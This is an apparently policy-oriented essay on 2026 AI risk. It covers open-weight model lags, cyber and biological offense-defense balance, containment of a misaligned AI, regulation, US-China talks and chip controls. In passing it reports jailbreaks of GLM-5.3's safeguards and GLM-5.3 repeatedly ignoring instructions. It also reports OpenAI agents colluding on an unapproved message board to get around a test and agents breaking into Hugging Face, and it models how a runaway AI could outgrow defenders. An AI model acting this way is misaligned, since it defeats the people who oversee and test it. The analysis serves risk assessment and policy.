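For the developers of open-weight models, the published lags err in the other direction. They are too long, because developers have a model before they release it. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before anyone could download it, and probably longer. A water utility can use the published lags to estimate roughly when criminals will have a capability, but someone worried about an accident inside Z.ai would have to allow for an earlier date.

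### Whether safeguards survive

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused most of the dangerous requests in Arena's test, but that result does not reliably predict how altered copies will behave. AISI warns that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

Some models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could also serve weapons research, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI's testers also found that safeguards hardly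 hindered their work with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

When a model spreads, faults relevant to loss of control spread along with its capabilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

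Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would be a more durable safeguard, because it leaves no hidden ability for somebody to uncover. It protects less well against an actor who already has the missing knowledge. It probably also suits biology better than computer security, since a model that is very good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at finding flaws in programs. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's hacking skills as "emergent" in its announcement.

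Modular training has a similar aim. It tries to confine some knowledge to one part of a model, which the developer can then leave out of the public version. Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also studies AI alignment, have recently researched this method. Amodei called their work promising in his July statement but gave no results. AISI thinks that several strategies together could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

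### The dispute of July 2026

Amodei was responding to a debate about whether governments should restrict open weights. News reports in July suggested that some American officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed later. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

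Amodei accepted most of the points about access and competition but neither of the claims about safety. He feared that attackers would have the advantage, especially in biology. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that this one would not address the danger because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which criminals are unlikely to be. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build a more powerful model than any American one, and it might well train that model in secret and never publish it.

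He asked for compulsory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, in addition to chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He wrote that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thought this might be possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too.

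Mowshowitz criticised the letter as the work of businesses that would profit if AI models became cheap, and thought it ignored how open weights differ from ordinary open-source software. Anton Leicht, whom he quotes, thought the signatories were fighting a ban that almost nobody wanted. Some of Amodei's critics accused Anthropic of using safety as an excuse to protect its business from free competitors. That suspicion is understandable, but the testing Amodei proposed would also apply to Anthropic's models. Huang rejected the complaint about distillation, arguing that every AI system has to learn from something and that people also learn from one another.

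How much compulsory testing differs from a ban depends on whether safeguards for open-weight models work. Mowshowitz believes that once models are capable enough, nobody can make them safe to release with open weights. If he is right, every such model should fail the test, and the law would in effect ban its release. If filtering or modular training works, some could pass. In either case, a purely American law would have left Z.ai free to publish GLM-5.3.

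Washington decided against a ban, according to Mozilla, and GLM-5.3 soon provided a partial test of the arguments. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly gone wrong in the month since its release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious software flaws followed. In a second post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert still expects people to muddle through, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The quiet first month is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and don't announce how they use it.

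### How long it is enough to correct the leaders

For cyberattacks, correcting only the leaders seems to give the rest of the world four to seven months after a capability first becomes public. Defenders can use that time to find flaws, as they did with Mythos Preview, but users aren't protected until they receive the fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

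AISI puts the cost of one long run in its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A run for each of 1,200 agents, the number in the OpenAI incident, would cost about $55,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,400 with V4-Pro. These prices hardly limit a criminal group, let alone a state. However, V4-Pro also got less far in the main simulation, and running more copies helps little if none of them can complete the next step.

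Cost still limits anything that needs a huge number of copies running for a long time. If 100,000 copies of GLM-5.2 each did one such run every day, they would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Using AI to develop better AI also requires chips for experiments. So the danger of a developer losing control of a vast, largely automated research programme should stay confined to the few richest companies and states for longer than the published lags suggest. These limits would matter less for a system that could steal the computing power it needed.

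The lags are a poorer guide to biological weapons. AISI says its results support no conclusions about other fields, though SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on biology tasks too. An attacker in biology may need only a few copies of a model and one success, so the cost of running it would offer little protection. If defences take years to build, as Amodei expects, even a ten-month lag would be too short.

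A leader might lengthen the lag by withholding its most dangerous model so that followers can't distil it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and Z.ai still came close to it within five months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so this case can't show what would have happened if all the leaders had withheld their models.

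## Whether the leaders' AI can protect against an uncorrected actor

Withholding a powerful model from public release lets defenders use it before attackers have anything similar. Whether this protects people from an uncorrected actor depends on how hard defending is compared with attacking, which can change as both sides get better tools.

### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For software, they expected extra effort to help attackers at first and defenders later. In their model, a system has N flaws. Attackers search for them with effort A and defenders with effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Attackers can use a flaw only if the defenders haven't found it too. The expected number of usable flaws is:

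S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share the defenders missed. The table applies the formula to a system with 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
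| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so attackers gain from searching harder. As effort grows, the defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, and then the number of attackers and the quality of their AI make no difference. This is the most favourable case for LeCun's claim that good AI will keep bad AI in check. Defenders also benefit from starting first. Under the formula, if they have already put in 9 units of effort when attackers put in their first 5, the attackers can expect to use only 0.5 flaws instead of 2.5.

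Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would help defenders. But defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

The model treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Suppose defenders have found all 10 flaws, but a hospital has installed only 6 of the fixes. Attackers who find 5 of the flaws can expect 2 of them to work against the hospital. The published fixes may also help the attackers, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the later advantage for defenders depends on organisations investing in defence.

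### What happened when defenders got Mythos first

Anthropic (2026) put the idea into practice in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to defenders including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the early results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

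Companies like these have staff who can repair their own code, but much of the internet also relies on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and had reported 530 serious flaws by 22 May. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and it expected many more fixes soon.

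By November the results for open-source software were still disappointing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and called this a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of those numbers, is fairer to Anthropic. It counted 629 fixes, including those that maintainers made without replying to Anthropic, and compared them with the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which gives a rate of about 12 per cent. Neither count includes the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and nearly a third of the findings were less than two months old. Both sources have a stake in the subject, since VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and KIberblick runs its own AI search for them.

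Even on the more generous count, most of the reported flaws still had no fix two months after anyone could download GLM-5.3. For this software, the defenders' head start ended before they had finished fixing the flaws.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that early discovery worked, or that criminals had easier ways in.

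The large number of reports also burdens the people who have to check them. KIberblick recounts that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and found only one real flaw, which was minor. In September the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped its security work for almost three weeks, and no emergency arose in that time. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and needed a rest.

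More AI may also help with repairs. Anthropic's business customers used a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promises to shift gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users. An AI system can write a fix quickly, but the owner of an old server may still not install it.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody had found a way to exploit it, and the security team couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't cause other problems.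 On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that attackers could use this flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it later used an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red to check reported flaws.

Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day. If they used similar AI tools, this is some evidence that such tools lead people to the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders. But the fix came 71 days later, and in that time an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw too.

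News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, so someone may have known about them before the leak. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory's decoy servers and monitors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. A researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on other decoys, which he had made easy to break into. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, and there was no mass exploitation.

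Website owners who updated within a day or two probably benefited from the early discovery. It is less clear that the discovery protected those who were slower. PHP no longer supports version 8.1 or older, and Deniz (2026) notes in *php2shell* that the PHP project published only minimal fixes, as source code, for three of those versions. The security commentator Sanabria points out that PHP also runs in old routers and office equipment. He thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws are so hard to exploit, because the public attack programs apparently didn't work. The security firm Trail of Bits had built a working one but kept it private.

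Some companies can protect people who are slow to patch their software, without needing their help. Cloudflare filters out suspicious traffic before it reaches its customers' websites, which partly protects customers who haven't updated. Someone got past its filter for the PHP flaws after Cloudflare invited people to try.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because the alarm is part of the reason so many people updated. New flaws are also still appearing. Another became public two days after the October fixes, and according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, PHP was still preparing the repair four weeks later.

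### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had found weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography while testing its own unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing bugs in the software won't remove them, and users will have to switch to different methods. NIST, the US standards agency, has already published replacements, called "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government first. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

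The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three American agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws. The same day, the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called their discovery a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments could be true if the flaws are serious but very few people know how to use them.

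For now, the secrecy protects everyone, including organisations that have done nothing to prepare, but only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies have already made it separately, and both warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Both plan to finish switching their own systems by the end of June 2027. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity run up to about seven months. If a follower found the weaknesses seven months after the announcement, in early July, the two companies would have finished switching days earlier, but a hospital that took two years to switch would be exposed for about 17 months.

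That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the companies used unreleased models, which followers may take longer to match. It may also be too optimistic for some secrets. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who has already recorded private messages could read them later, however quickly the sender switches to a safer method.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccines take far longer. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic viruses, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines. The first vaccines were ready within a year of the outbreak, but producing and distributing billions of doses took longer.

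Even a fast vaccine might come too late. If a new virus had infected 1,000 people and the number doubled every week, it would reach eight billion in 23 weeks. If masks and other precautions stretched the doubling time to four weeks, about 54,000 people would have been infected after the same 23 weeks. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, so eight billion is an upper extreme. The precautions have to be available when the outbreak starts, so somebody has to buy the equipment beforehand.

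Better AI may not make up for a late start. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave, which might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The leaders would also lose their advantage once further improvement was of little use. In software, reaching that limit would favour defenders, who would have found nearly every flaw, but in biology it might not, because no vaccine programme could prepare for every possible germ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report leaves open the wider question of how to steer the balance towards defence.

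How close this danger is depends on how much AI helps untrained people. Companies' own tests in 2025 couldn't rule out that their models meaningfully help novices, and SaferAI's tests found that GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, refused nothing. These results are good reasons for caution, but they are weaker evidence that a novice could carry out an attack, because someone could get correct answers from a model and still be unable to do the laboratory work.

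The defences Toner proposes don't require anyone to predict the germ. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some attacks before they begin, but only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't. But a country can protect its own people with stockpiles of protective equipment even if its neighbours have none, much as Brooks's islander can build a dike around their own land. A poor country may not be able to afford the equipment.

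### Containing a misaligned system with fewer resources

Carlsmith points out that whether an AI system succeeds in seizing power depends on the opposition it meets. A system that could overwhelm today's defences might fail against people with equally good AI and far more of it.

Suppose a careless developer loses control of a system that can use only a small share of the world's computing power. The leaders could run many more systems to look for copies of it and repair the weaknesses it exploits. Governments could seize the chips it runs on or cut off their electricity. The runaway system would have to avoid all of this while trying to grow, and it couldn't openly buy what it needed.

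The ratio of resources is a poor guide to who would win, however. Suppose the system starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power and doubles its share every month by breaking into more computers. If nobody stops it, it will have about half after nine months. If defenders also remove 40 per cent of its copies each month, it still grows by 20 per cent a month and reaches half after nearly three years. If they remove 60 per cent, it shrinks by 20 per cent a month. To contain it, defenders must remove more than half of its copies each month. A large advantage in computing power helps only if it lets them remove copies that quickly, and they would also need permission to search other people's computers.

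The doubling time is invented, and a system that could improve itself might grow faster. It might also do serious harm without growing. If a small system could help release a dangerous virus, the leaders' larger share of computing power would offer little protection. The argument for containment therefore depends on how strong the defences are against the worst harm a weaker system could do.

The defending systems may also have the same faults as the one they are meant to catch, because developers train them in similar ways. In July, OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board to help one another get around a test. If defending systems cooperated with a runaway system in the same way, having nine times as many would make the problem worse. Defenders could reduce this risk by using systems from several developers and keeping simpler safeguards that don't rely on AI.

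The incidents of 2026 provide only limited evidence about containment. People discovered and stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which is encouraging, but the agents involved were trying to do well in a test, not to survive a worldwide search.

### Who has to act in each case

| Danger | What the strongest defender can do for everyone | What others have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Find them and write fixes | Install the fixes |
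| Weak cryptography | Find the weakness and keep it secret for a while | Switch to the new standards |
| Engineered germs | Design a vaccine | Screen DNA orders, stockpile equipment, and make and distribute the vaccine |
| A weaker misaligned system | Search for copies and help shut them down | Give access to computers and the authority to act |

Finding flaws and designing vaccines are best-shot problems, because one success can serve the whole world. Correcting the leaders and giving defenders the leaders' best models helps most with these problems. In software and cryptography, protection then depends on how fast each organisation installs what the leaders provide. A slow organisation mostly endangers itself and its customers, unless attackers can use its computers to reach others or many organisations depend on it.

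Biological risk looks much more like a weakest-link problem, at least until countries have broad defences. A single released pathogen could spread everywhere, so every developer whose model could enable a release matters, including those far behind the leaders.

Containing a misaligned system is a best-shot problem if the strongest defenders are trustworthy and can remove copies faster than they spread. In that case, the world could survive one careless developer. But if the system could do something irreversible before anyone found it, every developer able to build such a system would have to be careful.

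These differences also mean that f, the chance that defences fail, varies by target. The same attacker and downloaded model might fail against a bank that installs fixes overnight but succeed at once against a clinic whose software no longer receives fixes.

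## Laggard jurisdictions and whether rules reach them

Some organisations will always be slow to protect themselves, so it matters whether anyone can force a careless developer to change before somebody gets hurt. In late 2026, the main rules for leading developers came from the European Union, two American states and China. Six companies also had a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Rules | Binding? | Main duties | Foreign developers? | Open-weight models? |
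|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Documentation; for models with "systemic risk", also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Yes, but with fewer duties unless they pose a systemic risk |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Yes on paper, but hard to enforce against a company with no business there | Yes |
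| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yes, if the model operates in New York | Yes |
| White House Accord | No | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls, board review | No | Only those of the six signatories |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Register and test a model before offering it to the public | Yes, if they serve the public in China | Only as public services in China, not as copies abroad |

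### Who escapes the rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine such companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

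Even so, the Act requires little from the developers of some models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. The developer of an openly licensed model that falls below the Act's computing threshold, as DeepSeek's V3 did, has to do little more than adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, unless the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk anyway.

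The Act also leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an accident during a company's own tests. California's law goes further by requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send the state summaries. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will allow only 72 hours. But California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies this large.

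The White House Accord includes all four frontier developers. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They made four commitments in September 2026 and added dates for them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has promised to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

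The Accord is a fair start for someone who thinks correcting the leaders is enough, but it leaves out every Chinese developer and Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo. Leicht argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that if even one major developer refused to join an industry slowdown, the world would still face almost as much risk.

Whether that is right depends on how dangerous one careless developer is. Suppose there are five uncorrected developers and no defences. If each has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, correcting four of them lowers the risk from 83 to 30 per cent, but if each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk falls only from nearly 100 to 90 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, Leicht could be right if the remaining developer used the others' restraint to race ahead.

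### How rules spread

A government can sometimes change a foreign company's behaviour by threatening to shut it out of a large market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about a month later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

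However, a company can withhold its product instead of complying. Meta refused to sign the code, and had already declined to license some models that handle images to users in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. DeepSeek told the Italian authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block on its chatbot, but Italians could still download the model. Restricting market access therefore works best on companies that want paying customers, and poorly on a developer that gives its model away.

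Making safe conduct a condition of sale also fails if the careful companies won't sell to the careless ones. Anthropic's head of national security told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that the company refuses to serve any firm with majority Chinese ownership, anywhere in the world. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means Anthropic can't set such conditions for those firms.

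Governments also copy one another. New York's governor signed the state's law only after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold to decide which models need extra safety measures. But Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and has no fines. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

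China's experience is some evidence against that fear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks it has not dramatically slowed innovation. But these rules don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, so they provide little evidence about how much a law that did would slow innovation.

A company may also apply one standard everywhere because training a separate model for each country would cost too much. This explanation is plausible for safety methods that a developer builds into training, since they affect every copy of the model. It is less plausible for filters and for rules about who may use a model, both of which a company can change by country.

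Strict rules might instead drive developers away. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since California's law took effect in January 2026, but its duties are light, so this is weak evidence about stricter laws. Computing work moves more easily than companies do. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) describes how a Singapore company, Megaspeed, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, which lets them use chips that American companies may not ship to China.

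### What China's government and developers say

Chinese developers trail the American leaders in ability but have an unusually large influence because they release open weights. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the platform's downloads, more than American ones. Other developers have made over 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A fault in a popular Chinese model can therefore reach users in countries with much stricter rules.

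China's tests were not designed mainly for that problem. They focus heavily on forbidden content, and the rules apply to services for the Chinese public. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but the three assessed in the *AI Safety Index* still have no full safety framework.

China's government takes extreme AI risks seriously, at least in its documents. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control. At Shenzhen, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, so in public he sounded more favourable to safety rules than Trump did. China is also building its own international body for AI governance, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

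Yet China dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown in September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Chinese commentators again accused the leading companies of protecting their own position, and Liu Dian of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that audits and testing would burden newcomers more than established firms.

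The newspaper also pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise about $100 billion by selling shares, and that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. The timing is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the spending is a weaker one because a company that slows its research still needs chips to serve its customers. Liu's point about costs could be true even if the danger is real, in which case the remedy would be to help small developers pay for tests.

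### The incident hotline

China and the United States have nevertheless kept talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe almost the same agreement, but the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

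The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead. In the five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement, China might have concluded that the American government was responsible. The American government could have used the channel to explain the accident promptly, if it knew about it.

It is hard to judge how well this would work. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September visit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups it produced.

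US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to go further, saying in remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. These could require a lot or very little, depending on the terms officials write down.

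Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement about the purpose of US-China talks on AI risk. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for a crisis-management arrangement in which the two governments define red lines. Triolo's goal is easier to reach, but a crisis hotline only helps after something has gone wrong and does not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control.

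### Whether an American slowdown would hand China the lead

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks a continued American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, a slowdown would leave the dangerous capabilities to a developer that American regulators can't inspect.

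The opposite view is that China would also benefit from more time. The Center for American Progress argues that work on controlling AI lacks time rather than money or chips, and that the United States and China could together provide that time. Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie interview, thinks China's reaction in September reflected its rivalry with the United States more than a settled position, and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

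A slowdown would need China's cooperation only if it lasted longer than the American lead. China has an interest in preventing a runaway system or a man-made epidemic. But, as Salib expects, it probably won't accept second place permanently, and what it has agreed to so far requires very little of its developers. The evidence that China shares an interest in avoiding accidents is therefore much better than the evidence that it would accept limits on capability.

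### Chip controls as a substitute for agreement

The United States can slow Chinese developers without their consent by restricting their access to advanced chips. Chhabra told the senators that China has plenty of electricity and talent, and that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and thought production was probably around a hundred times greater.

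More recent estimates also show a wide gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's total supply, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, equals the computing power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That would be about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold.

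Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced other chips through universities.

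It seems from these numbers that the controls limit how much Chinese developers can do but can't keep them from training a powerful model. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1 per cent of the smuggled chips, about 6,600, could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly six months, enough to pass California's threshold. All 660,000 could do it in less than two days if somebody could gather them in one place and keep them fully used. Real training runs are less efficient, but a delay of a few months would not change the conclusion.

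In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close some of the gaps with a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power from advanced chips. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. It is too early to know how well the rule works.

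At the same time, the United States has relaxed another control. Chhabra had urged it not to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, but by November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200 with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips. He took this as a sign of weakness, since he thinks China is many years behind. The low orders could also mean that years of controls have persuaded China never to depend on American chips again, which would eventually reduce American influence.

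The leaders met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, so the controls have not made talks impossible. Their main limitation is that a Chinese developer with half as many chips may build a dangerous system later but has no more reason to test it carefully. The developer can also save computing power by distilling American models.

### What the two countries could verify

An agreement to slow down would need each side to believe that the other was keeping it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work inside laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine digital records. It says they could make a large secret training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. Singer is more cautious, calling the science of verification "nascent" and saying it isn't yet clear what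 is technically possible.

| What a rival would want to know | How it might check | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Good for about 10,000 chips, poor below 100 |
| How big a training run is | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Promising at declared sites |
| How many chips a country has | Sales records and declarations | Poor for China because of smuggling |
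| Whether researchers have found a better training method | Interviews and lists of staff | Poor |
| Whether somebody is secretly running a copied model | Intelligence work | Very poor |

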